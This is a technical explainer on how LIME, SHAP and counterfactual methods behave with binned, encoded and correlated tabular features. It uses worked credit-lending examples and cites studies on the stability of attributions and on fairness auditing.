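With default settings, LIME's coefficients also depend only on which bins a row falls into. Suppose a model rejects everyone who earns less than 45,000 dollars, and two applicants earning 40,000 and 48,000 dollars fall into the same bins. Apart from sampling noise, LIME gives them the same explanation, even though the model rejects one and accepts the other. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the surrogate therefore cannot match the prediction for every row in a bin, so LIME lacks the efficiency property of Shapley values.

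### When a coefficient vanishes

Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for a LIME coefficient gives zero whenever the column's mean in the row's own bin equals the average of its means in the other bins, however large the model's weight on that column. They produced this result by changing only the number of bins. They explained a linear model with ten columns, using training values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a row near the centre. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly nonzero. With five, the row fell in the middle bin of every column, and all ten coefficients were nearly zero.

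If the lender's applicants have incomes symmetric around 50,000 dollars, LIME gives an applicant earning 46,000 dollars −0.16 for income with four bins and 0 with five. The Shapley value is −0.08. With four bins, an applicant earning just over 50,000 dollars gets +0.16, so a small raise across that boundary reverses the sign.

This problem can also occur with an even number of bins, such as the library's ready-made quartiles and deciles, because income is usually skewed. If the four quartile bins average $20,000, $32,000, $50,000 and $98,000, the third bin's average equals the average of the other three, and everyone in it gets zero for income under the default settings. For someone in that bin who earns $60,000, the Shapley value would be +0.2.

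Kernel width can have the same effect in a simplified version of LIME, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had analysed earlier in *Explaining the Explainer*. This version weights rows by distances between actual values instead of by mismatched bins. They used it to explain the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further columns that the model ignores. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared.

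This happens because a narrower kernel pulls the centre of the weighted rows away from the column's mean and towards the explained value. If the centre lands on the midpoint of the explained row's bin, the rows outside the bin balance those inside and the coefficient is zero. For a bin from a to b in a column with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the critical width satisfies

$$w^2 = \sigma^2\,\frac{2x_j - a - b}{a + b - 2\mu},$$

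provided that the right-hand side is positive. For the applicant earning 40,000 dollars, in a bin from 36,500 to 50,000, it is about 13,900 dollars. Nothing about that figure would warn an analyst not to use it.

The default software avoids this failure because its weights depend only on matching bins. The kernel width does not affect the coefficients for a linear model, but it still matters for nonlinear ones. Garreau and von Luxburg varied the width for a nonlinear model trained on wine data and saw a coefficient change sign, which would turn a reported positive influence into a negative one. All coefficients vanish as the width approaches zero. They therefore recommend large widths and consider the default satisfactory.

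### Choosing a kernel width

*Green LIME* (2025) instead recommends a narrow kernel for highly nonlinear models, because a wider one cannot isolate local behaviour. It adds that a reasonable width is hard or impossible to specify without knowing the shape of the model's decision surface. The two recommendations serve different aims. A wide kernel gives stable coefficients that reveal little about the individual row, while a narrow one leaves few effective rows to fit.

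A kernel width also makes sense only for the distance it was designed for. In *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*, Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) explained a model of breast cancer data with 30 columns. They replaced the Euclidean distance with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, but kept the default width. Their stability index, which is high when repeated runs give similar coefficients, fell from 99 to 9.

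A generated row that mismatches in 22 columns has a Euclidean distance of √22, or 4.7, and a weight of 0.52. Its Manhattan distance is 22, which gives it a weight of less than one millionth, so a handful of rows determines the fit. Changing the kernel width from 0.75√M to 0.75M restored the index to 99. The two distances then ranked the features almost identically, differing by an average of 0.2 places instead of 8.7.

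Researchers have tried to automate these choices. OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances the explanation's stability against how closely it fits the model. Some methods generate more rows until the explanation stabilizes, and others replace random sampling with clusters of training rows.

LIME's coefficients can be stable across repeated runs and still describe the model badly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested LIME on neural networks for eight tabular datasets. With a linear surrogate, explanations from repeated runs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means the coefficients keep the same proportions. But the surrogate accounted for between 24% and 89% of the variation in the network's outputs, depending on the dataset.

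Replacing the linear surrogate with a smoothed decision tree increased the share of variation captured on seven of eight datasets, including from 30% to 96% for Californian house prices. The share fell on the eighth, and explanations varied more between runs, especially on images of digits stored as tables. LIME returns the surrogate's fit with its coefficients, and an analyst should read the fit first, because a linear surrogate that misses 70% of the variation offers little basis for ranking features. Even a good fit needs care, since a generated row can match the applicant's bins and still differ greatly in dollar amounts.

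*Regional Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about fitting a line where a category makes the output jump. Default LIME's coefficient still measures an average difference in output between matching and non-matching rows, but that average may not describe any particular applicant if a permanent job matters much more at low incomes than at high ones.

### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected applicant may care less about how much each feature contributed than about what would have led to approval. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 to answer with a counterfactual: the row x′ closest to the applicant's row x that gets the desired decision. Their method minimises

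$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{\mathrm{MAD}_j},$$

where y′ is the desired output and λ is a weight that the search increases until x′ comes close enough to it. MAD is the median absolute deviation: take each value's distance from the column's median, and then the median of those distances. A few very high incomes barely affect it, whereas they can inflate a standard deviation or a range.

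The measure fails when more than half the rows in a column share the same value, because the median absolute deviation (MAD) is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. For example, if 70% of applicants have permanent jobs, coded as 1, the median is 1 and most applicants are at distance 0 from it. Columns such as capital gains, which are zero for most people, have the same problem. The software then needs a substitute value, which is one more hidden choice about how much a difference in one column counts relative to a difference in another.

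These rates can determine which explanation an applicant receives. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score 1 or more, and someone with an income of 25,000 dollars and no permanent job scores 0.5. Either a permanent job or another 25,000 dollars of income would raise the score to 1.

| Distance | Earn 25,000 dollars more | Get a permanent job | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.25 | 1 | Permanent job |
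| MAD (about 13,500 dollars) | 1.85 | 1 | Permanent job |
| Gower, before averaging | 0.125 | 1 | Higher income |

With Gower distance, the lender recommends that the applicant double their income, because the distance counts a new job as equal to a 200,000-dollar change in income. The two changes should be weighted by how difficult each is for this applicant, which none of the formulas measures. The lender can avoid guessing these weights by showing the applicant both options.

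DiCE, published by Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan in 2020, generates several counterfactuals at once and favors sets whose members differ from one another. It defines one distance for numerical columns, the average change in MADs, and another for categorical columns, the share that changed. If an analyst adds the two with equal weight, how much a changed category counts relative to a numerical change depends on how many columns of each type the table has. On the Adult income data, with four numerical and eight categorical columns, changing one category adds as much distance as moving one numerical column by half a MAD. On a common credit-default table, with fourteen numerical and nine categorical columns, it adds as much as a move of about 1.6 MADs.

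Benchmarks also have to choose how to weigh a change in one column against a change in another. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets in a common test, because earlier studies had used different data splits, encodings and measures. It rescales every numerical column to run from 0 to 1, then combines the Euclidean distance on those columns with the number of changed categories, weighting each part in proportion to the number of columns of that type. A change across the whole range of income therefore counts as one unit, as in Gower distance, and methods that avoid changing categories have an advantage on closeness.

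### Columns that cannot change

The nearest counterfactual may require an applicant to become younger. Most current software lets the analyst mark columns as immutable, which is equivalent to assigning an infinite distance to any change in them. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) instead lets the people concerned name the features they are willing to change, then searches for similar rows by Gower distance. Some columns also need a limit on the direction of change, since age, for example, can only increase.

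Categories are difficult for Wachter's method and DiCE because both follow the model's gradient. The version of Wachter's method in a widely used library changes only numerical columns, so its counterfactuals could never include a change to a permanent job. DiCE treats the yes-or-no columns of a one-hot encoding as continuous during the search, adds a penalty to keep each group of columns close to a valid category, and then selects the category whose column has the largest value.

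### Keeping the changes plausible

A small change can still produce an implausible row, such as a new job combined with twelve years at the current employer. Several methods therefore learn what real rows look like. REVISE and CCHVAE use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. They search among the compressed rows, so the reconstructed counterfactual tends to resemble the data. REVISE follows gradients, while CCHVAE needs only the model's outputs because it samples in a widening sphere until the model's decision changes.

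Optimising plausibility makes the results more realistic. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026), all the methods that did so produced consistently plausible rows on two datasets, while Wachter's method and three others did worse on both. But *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compared eight algorithms on 140 datasets and found that plausibility often reduced the variety of the suggestions, especially where columns were strongly related. Methods that changed few columns stayed closer to the original row.

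Moving a row through a compressed space also tends to change nearly every number slightly. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) addresses this with two networks. One learns to move a rejected row towards similar accepted rows, and the other selects which columns may change. Columns that aren't selected keep exactly their original values, and immutable columns are never selected.

The FlowCF paper compares its method with six others, including Wachter's, DiCE, REVISE and CCHVAE, on six datasets, four of which mix numerical and categorical columns. Each method explained the same 1,000 rows per dataset. FlowCF changed 29% of the numerical features, against 89% for the best competitor, and moved them 70% less. It was comparable on the other criteria.

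An applicant can act on a short list of changes much more easily than on small adjustments to almost every figure in the application. The result covers only neural network classifiers and counts only counterfactuals that flipped the decision. FlowCF doesn't run the lender's model when it generates a suggestion, so the lender should score the suggested row with its model before promising the applicant anything.

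## How encoding and binning change an attribution

Most models accept only numbers, so analysts convert each category into one or more numbers before training. They also often replace exact ages or incomes with ranges, which are easier to read. Both steps usually happen before anyone thinks about explanations, but they affect how many features the explainer divides the credit for a prediction among and which artificial rows it feeds to the model.

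### Ways to turn a category into numbers

Besides one-hot columns and embeddings, the common encodings are ordinal encoding, which numbers the categories, and target encoding. Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its rows, so "west" might become the past default rate of borrowers in the west.

| Encoding | What the model might receive for "west" | Scores from an explainer |
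|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | 3 | 1 |
| One-hot | 0, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Target | 0.12 | 1 |
| Embedding | 0.4, −1.1 | 2 |

Analysts mostly choose an encoding to make the model more accurate. *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (Zhu, Qiu and Fu, 2024) tested 14 encoders with eight kinds of model on 28 datasets. One-hot encoding suits models that weight and add their inputs, because these models can learn weights that reproduce any other encoding. Target encoding suits trees, because a single split can then separate all the high-risk categories from the low-risk ones.

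Ordinal encoding imposes an order that the categories don't have, as *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) points out. If north is 1, south is 2 and west is 3, a tree can isolate the north with one split but needs two to isolate the south. Renumbering the regions and retraining can therefore produce a different tree with different attributions.

Target encoding gives each category one number, but that number reflects both the category's record and how much data there is on it. Hernández (2026), in *When is simple target encoding optimal?*, gives the usual formula as

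$$r = \frac{k + m\mu}{n + m},$$

where n is the number of training rows in the category, k is the number of those rows with the outcome, μ is the overall rate, and m is a smoothing strength that the analyst sets or tunes. Suppose 10% of all borrowers default and m is 20, a common preset. An occupation with 1,000 borrowers and 50 defaults gets 5.1%. An occupation with two borrowers and no defaults gets 9.1%, almost the overall rate.

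A near-zero attribution for the second occupation would reflect a lack of data, not evidence that its members are average risks. The encoded value also depends on m, so an occupation whose only two borrowers both defaulted is encoded as 18% when m is 20 and 55% when m is 2. Hernández estimates that 17% to 42% of new rows in advertising click logs and a table of book ratings belong to even rarer categories, which occur at most once in the training data.

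Leave-one-out encoding, a variant that Jiang and colleagues describe, excludes a row's own outcome from its category's average. Two training rows from the same category therefore get different numbers if their outcomes differ, while new rows from that category all get the same number. If an analyst uses encoded training rows as background data, this artificial difference affects the explanation.

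Some encodings are also much easier to read than others. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable versus Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection*, compared seven encoding methods on 590,540 card transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. One column of card identifiers had 13,553 different values. Their most readable method sorts a column's values by smoothed fraud rate and groups them into a few tiers, which an auditor can interpret in a way that a list of 30 embedding numbers doesn't allow. For example, outlook.com addresses are in the top tier with a fraud rate of 16.5%, and comcast addresses are in the lowest with 1.2%.

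Using the readable tiers reduces accuracy only slightly. Han and colleagues measured the probability that a model ranks a random fraudulent transaction above a random legitimate one. With the same boosted-tree model, this probability was 0.961 for embeddings, 0.957 for target encoding, 0.955 for tiers and 0.952 for one-hot encoding. The gap between tiers and embeddings was wider on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare frauds, where tiers scored 0.770 and embeddings 0.793. The comparison covers only one dataset, and the team split it at random instead of by date, which may inflate the scores of encodings based on past fraud rates.

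### Rows with two occupations or none

One-hot encoding turns a column with 15 occupations into 15 yes-or-no columns. Every real row has a 1 in exactly one of these columns, but KernelSHAP and LIME treat them as 15 separate features.

Suppose KernelSHAP explains the prediction for a nurse using a background row for a driver. If a mask marks the nurse column as known and the driver column as unknown, the composite row has a 1 in both columns, so the model scores someone with two occupations. The reverse mask gives a row with no occupation. Marking both columns as known gives an ordinary nurse, and marking both as unknown gives an ordinary driver. Half of all masks therefore produce an impossible row whenever the background row has a different occupation.

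LIME draws each column independently. If the 15 occupations are equally common and the analyst declares each yes-or-no column as a separate categorical feature, 38% of the generated rows have exactly one occupation, 36% have none and 26% have more than one. The training data contain no rows with none or more than one, so the model's outputs for those rows depend on arbitrary details of how it was fitted.

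Integer codes avoid this problem, but their averages are as meaningless in background data as in a baseline. To save time, KernelSHAP users often cluster the background rows and keep only the cluster centres, where the average region code might be 1.8. Patel notes that a one-hot step turns such a code into all zeros, which represents a person with no region, and therefore uses 40 real training rows as the background.

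*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a clustering option that rounds each average to the nearest value observed in the column. The result is a valid code, but it may not be a sensible one. For example, an average of 1.8 becomes 2, the code for south, even if nobody in the cluster lives there.

### Adding up the scores of one-hot columns

Scoring every category separately can make an explanation too long to follow, as *LionForests* (2019) points out for a column of countries. The usual remedy is to add the scores together.

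Adding the columns' attributions works for the lender's model because the model is a sum. The lender can write the employment term as 0.5 × permanent or as 0.25 + 0.25 × permanent − 0.25 × temporary without changing anyone's score. For the applicant without a permanent job, the whole −0.25 goes to the "permanent" column in the first version, while each column gets −0.125 in the second, so the total is the same.

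Adding up the Shapley values of a category's one-hot columns can give the wrong total when the category interacts with another feature. Suppose a model has one column for region A and another for region B, and outputs 1 only if the first is 1, the second is 0 and income is high. The applicant is from region A and has a high income, while the background row is a person from region B with a low income. In every order of revealing the applicant's three values, the output stays at 0 until the last one is revealed, so each gets 1/3. Adding the two region scores gives region 2/3 and income 1/3, whereas treating region as a single feature gives each 1/2.

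If region is a single player, the only two players are region and income. Each comes last in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2.

The second condition is redundant because nobody in region A is also in region B, so the shorter rule "region is A and income is high" gives the same output for every possible applicant. Under this rule the column for B has no effect, and the other two columns get 1/2 each, as in the two-condition example in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022). Region's total is 1/2 whether the analyst adds the columns or treats them as one player. Adding the columns therefore gives region 2/3 under the longer rule and 1/2 under the shorter one, although the two rules are equivalent for every possible applicant.

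The difference comes entirely from an impossible row. Income's score is a weighted average of how much high income raises the output in each state of the two region columns.

| Region in the composite row | Weight | Effect of income, longer rule | Effect of income, shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, from the background row | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Both A and B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither A nor B | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
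| A, from the applicant | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Income's score | | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The rules differ only for someone who lives in both regions at once. That row has a weight of 1/6, which is the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. In total, a third of the weight in income's score falls on rows with two regions or none. Treating region as one player moves this weight to the two real regions, which then each have a weight of 1/2.

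The error persists when more features are involved. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, write the Shapley value as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{\tilde f_S}{|S|},$$

where $\tilde f_S$ is the part of the output that arises only from the features in S acting together. Each interaction is thus split equally among its members, and a category with two columns in the interaction gets two shares. If the longer rule also required three more conditions on other features, region would get 2/6 by summing and 1/5 as a single player.

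Adding up the Shapley values of one-hot columns can give a category the wrong attribution even when the method avoids impossible rows. Conditional Shapley values draw the unknown columns from their distribution given the known ones, so they never combine two regions, but one-hot encoding still adds players to the game. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves that the encoded columns, treated as one player, get the same conditional Shapley value as the original category. The sum of their separate values generally differs from it. In a simulated example with three numerical columns and a category with three values, the sum often had the wrong sign, and the scores of the numerical columns also changed.

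How often this matters depends on the data. In *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) trained a random forest on four categorical columns of the Adult census data: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Switching from summing the Shapley values of a column's encoded categories to treating those categories as a single player changed the ranking of the columns for 10% of 5,000 people. For one of them, education went from important to unimportant. An analyst can't tell which rankings would change without doing the second calculation.

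### Explaining the whole pipeline

The simplest repair is to explain the model together with its encoding step. Hwang, Lee and colleagues write the predictor as

$$f(x) = g(T(x)),$$

where x is the row in its original columns, T is the fixed preparation step, such as one-hot encoding and rescaling, and g is the trained model. KernelSHAP then works on f instead of g:

1. It combines the explained row and a background row in the original columns, copying region as a whole from one or the other.
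2. T encodes the composite row, which has exactly one region.
3. g scores the encoded row.

Each original column gets one score, so no summing is necessary. In Patel's experiment, the explainer worked with 12 columns while the random forest received 106. Without the pipeline, occupation alone would have received 15 scores.

An analyst can get a similar benefit in LIME by supplying each categorical feature as one column of codes and declaring that column categorical. LIME then samples a feature such as occupation as a single value.

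The pipeline approach rules out TreeSHAP, the fast method for tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP works on the columns that the trees split on and can't treat T as part of the model. Hwang and colleagues used the slower KernelSHAP, partly because it let them explain trees and neural networks in the same way.

Laberge and Pequignot offer a faster solution for trees. Their Partition-TreeSHAP takes a list of which encoded columns belong to the same original feature and switches those columns together. It therefore ignores leaves that can be reached only if one region column comes from the applicant and another from the background row. The ordinary algorithm includes these leaves in the scores. Partition-TreeSHAP also works for embeddings, whose numbers mean little individually. The SHAP library didn't support such grouping when they published the method in 2022.

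Neither solution makes all composite rows realistic. Each row has one valid occupation and one valid level of education, but its values may still be absurd together, such as an age of 17 and a doctorate. Two columns that record the same fact also remain separate players, so they can split its score. The Adult data contain education both as a label and as a number, and Patel dropped the number to avoid this.

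### How binning changes the row being explained

Binning can reduce a column's score, increase it or leave it unchanged. If a model expects exact incomes, the analyst must choose a number to represent each bin, such as the midpoint or the median. The table shows the effect for the lender's applicant, using the same background incomes of $40,000 and $60,000.

| Treatment of income (thousands of dollars) | Applicant's income in the model | Credit score | Attribution to income |
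|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 40 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bins 0–50 and 50–100, medians | 40 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Bins 0–50 and 50–100, midpoints | 25 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| One bin 20–80, midpoint | 50 | 1.0 | 0 |

With midpoints, income looks more than twice as important as before. With a single wide bin, income looks irrelevant and the credit score reaches 1, so the lender would approve the application. All four rows use the same model formula but different input values for the applicant.

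Patel proved that this is all that happens in KernelSHAP. Let q be the function that replaces one column's value with the number for its bin. A composite row takes that column either from the explained row x or from a background row b, so it makes no difference whether the binning comes before or after the combination:

$$q\bigl(\text{composite}(x, b, S)\bigr) = \text{composite}\bigl(q(x), q(b), S\bigr).$$

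Here S is the set of features taken from x. Every run of the model therefore receives the same row either way, so explaining a model with a binning step in front gives the same attributions as explaining the original model for a binned person against binned background data. Patel checked this on 12 people, and the two calculations matched exactly for all of them.

In the lending table, −0.5 is therefore a correct attribution for someone who earns 25,000 dollars, compared with people who earn 25,000 or 75,000, but a poor one for the applicant, who earns 40,000.

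The identity doesn't hold for LIME, which generates its rows on the original scale. When its own binning is off, LIME fits a straight line in exact age to a model whose output changes with age only at the bin edges. Patel calculated the explanations both ways, and the coefficients differed by up to 0.016.

### Age and race in census data

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how much such choices matter on 2018 American Community Survey data for Virginia. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using eight features of 46,144 people. The other was to predict whether a person has public health insurance, using 16 features of 25,524 people. The researchers used XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, and one-hot encoded all the categories.

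For one person in the income data, age had a score of 0.99 and ranked first. The team then grouped ages into 12 bins of equal width and represented each bin by its median age. With the same model, the score fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place. Both explanations were consistent with the model's decision, so a reader could not have detected the change from the decision.

By Patel's identity, the second figure describes someone whose age is the median of the bin, compared with a population whose ages have been shifted in the same way. If ages run from 17 to 94, each bin covers about six and a half years, so the shift is at most a few years, which can be enough to move an age across a split in one of the trees.

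In their main tests, Hwang and colleagues trained a new model for each way of binning age. With more bins, age became more important on average and ranked first for more people. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. A model given only a broad age range has less information and may rely more on other columns, so these changes don't show that SHAP failed.

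The researchers had to decide which racial groups to distinguish. They started with four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and tried several ways of merging them. Keeping any one group separate, combining the rest and retraining the model lowered race's average score. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another brought race's importance close to zero. The scores still added up to the model's original decision for 98% of people.

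A low score for this merged column cannot show that a model treats White and Black people alike, because the column no longer distinguishes them. An auditor checking for unequal treatment needs an explanation that keeps the two groups separate. The exact figures for race also warrant some caution, because Hwang and colleagues obtained them by summing the scores of one-hot columns.

### Separating the effect of binning from random variation

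KernelSHAP and LIME both rely on random samples, so their scores change somewhat from run to run even if nothing else does. The 2025 census study did not compare the changes it found with this variation. Patel's November 2026 experiment made this comparison and applied both explainers to the same people.

Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 32,561 rows of the Adult data and then froze it. A binning step replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before it reached the forest. The six binned conditions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, repeating KernelSHAP three times and LIME five times with different random seeds. Patel turned off LIME's own binning because it would have binned age even in the unbinned condition.

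Patel measured the noise by comparing repeated explanations of the unbinned model. The median change in age's score between two runs was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The table shows the median change caused by binning as a multiple of this noise.

| Bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
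| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's in only two, both with three bins. Using three bins of equal width replaced every age under about 41 with 29, so a large effect is unsurprising. The ratio of 59 is also high in large part because KernelSHAP's noise is low. The change itself was 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability.

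A ratio below 1 means that someone who ran LIME once before binning and once after, with different seeds, couldn't distinguish the effect of binning from chance. Binning may still have had an effect. Patel compared the binned and unbinned explanations using the same random seed, which removes most of the noise from that comparison, whereas the noise floor comes from comparing different seeds.

These results don't make LIME the safer choice either. Patel offers three possible reasons for LIME's weaker response and could not separate them. First, Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average, so any change in the prediction has to appear in some feature's score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. Second, LIME's straight line may average out the steps that binning creates. Third, LIME's greater noise may hide a real effect. The second reason fits what LIME's coefficient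 measures, because a line across the whole range of ages has nearly the same slope whether the ages are exact or rounded to bin midpoints, even if the prediction for a particular person has changed.

The usual checks on a model would have missed most of these changes. Binning changed the predicted class of at most 5.8% of the 120 people, and the forest's ability to rank people by income fell only from 0.914 to 0.910 in the worst case. But depending on the condition, between 45% and 94% of people had an unusually large change in KernelSHAP's age score while their predicted class stayed the same. Patel counted a change as unusually large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between repeated runs.

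### Why the studies differ on rankings

Patel found that binning hardly affected the order of the features. In every condition, the median rank correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. In the median case, the three most important features also stayed the same. This seems to contradict Hwang and colleagues, who saw age move by up to 20 places.

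Much of the difference arises because the income study ranked each one-hot column separately, while Patel ranked the 12 original columns. The income data have only eight features, so age could not move 20 places in a list of the original features. Many one-hot columns have small scores, so a modest change in age's score can move it past several of them.

The studies also summarised their results differently. Hwang and colleagues followed the rank of age itself and reported large shifts for individuals. Patel's correlation covers all 12 features, most of which were not binned, and is reported for the median person. But with three bins of equal width, age's own rank in Patel's experiment changed by at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP and 62% under LIME.

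Retraining probably accounts for some of the remaining difference, since Hwang and colleagues retrained the model in their main tests and Patel kept it frozen. When Patel trained a second forest on binned ages and explained its predictions for 60 people, the typical change in KernelSHAP's age score was about twice as large as with the frozen forest and the same number of bins. The datasets and models also differed, and Patel tested only one column of one table.

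Someone who reads only the top three features may never notice that age was binned, but someone who compares the size of age's score with occupation's may draw a different conclusion because of the binning. If the model uses exact ages, the analyst can avoid this problem by calculating the score from the exact age and showing the age range only as a label.

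## Correlated features and the two kinds of Shapley value

Treating occupation as one feature stops KernelSHAP from scoring a person with two occupations. The method can still score a 17-year-old with a doctorate, because it draws values for the unknown features from everyone in the data. An explainer could instead draw them only from people who share the known values, so that a 17-year-old gets an education level found among 17-year-olds. The two rules agree when features are independent, but the columns of a table usually aren't, and researchers have argued since 2019 about which rule is right.

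### The two value functions

Let S be the set of known features and $x_S$ the explained row's values for them. The marginal value function, also called interventional, is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the unknown features, drawn from the whole population. The conditional value function, also called observational, is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr],$$

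which is the model's average output over the people whose known features match the explained row. The marginal version copies all the unknown features from the same background row, so they keep their relationships with one another. It breaks only the link between the known features and the unknown ones.

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. They could be an applicant's income and monthly spending, measured in standard deviations from the average. The applicant whose prediction we want to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the model outputs 1, compared with an average output of 0.

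| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Spending | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ only when spending alone is known. The marginal version then draws incomes from everyone, and these average 0. The conditional version draws them from people who spend one standard deviation more than average. Because the correlation is 0.9, these people's incomes average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

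Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the marginal Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and the conditional ones are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.45.$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional value of income for any linear model $a x_1 + b x_2$ with two such features and correlation ρ:

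$$\phi_1 = a x_1 + \tfrac12\,\rho\,(b x_1 - a x_2).$$

The first term is the marginal value, and the second moves credit between the features in proportion to their correlation. Income's attribution therefore depends on the applicant's spending, even though the model does not use spending. For someone whose income is one standard deviation above average and whose spending is one below, income gets 1.45 and spending gets −0.45. Income gets more than the whole output because the low spending, taken alone, predicts a low income.

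### The cost of marginal values

The marginal method estimates the expected output when only income is known by pairing the applicant's income with spending values drawn from everyone. Half of these rows have below-average spending, but only about 2% of real people with that income spend so little. The implausible rows don't affect the attribution here because the model ignores spending. If a model uses both columns, however, it is evaluated on combinations that rarely occur in its training data, and the resulting outputs are used to calculate the attribution.

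*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where nearly every composite row is impossible. An analyst adds a column that is the product of two others. When the two original columns are known and the product isn't, the method copies a product from a background row, and this value almost never equals the product of the two known values.

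Marginal values can also differ between models that make the same prediction on every real row. In the earlier example of a lender that records income twice, suppose the application form and the tax return always agree. The applicant's income is again 10,000 dollars below average. For any real applicant, the formulas in the table all give the same score.

| Income part of the score | Marginal: form | Marginal: tax return | Conditional: each column |
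|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × form | −0.2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.01 × form + 0.01 × tax return | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.05 × form − 0.03 × tax return | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

The marginal values correctly describe three different formulas. The difference between the formulas would matter if the columns ever disagreed, for example because an applicant overstated their income on the form. If the columns never disagree, the applicant learns nothing useful from the +0.3 for a low income on the tax return.

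Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, point out that anyone can rewrite a model in this way to hide its dependence on a feature. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal attribution to sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional attributions stayed similar.

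The zero is correct in the sense that changing the entry for sex no longer affects the output. An auditor would be wrong to infer that the network now treats men and women differently from before, since the network can reconstruct much of the same information from other columns. Comparing the predictions for men and women directly would show this without Shapley values.

Frye and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They generated rows of 20 features. In most rows, all 20 clustered around the same number, either 0 or 1, but in 1% of rows the first five clustered around the other number. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, identified these outliers perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest attributions.

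Marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often. The marginal method mixes values from the two clusters, so it creates new outliers when explaining an existing one. These error rates are stronger evidence than a judgement of plausibility, but the researchers could sample the conditional distributions exactly because they had generated the data, whereas a lender would have to estimate them.

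### The cost of conditional values

Conditional values avoid impossible rows, but in the income example they give 0.45 to a column the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, yet the other seven also received conditional attributions. If a lender removed a sensitive feature from its model, a reviewer who saw such an attribution might wrongly conclude that the model still used the feature.

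This is consistent with the dummy axiom, which applies to the value function rather than the model. Revealing only spending raises the conditional v from 0 to 0.9, so spending contributes to the value that the Shapley formula divides among the features.

Conditional values also require an estimate of how the unknown features are distributed given the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi examined the simplest estimate, an average over the training rows that match the known values exactly. If every value in the explained row is unique, only that row matches, and revealing any one feature gives the full prediction. All features then receive equal attributions, regardless of the model. A tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Better estimators avoid the problem, but they require another model of how the columns are related.

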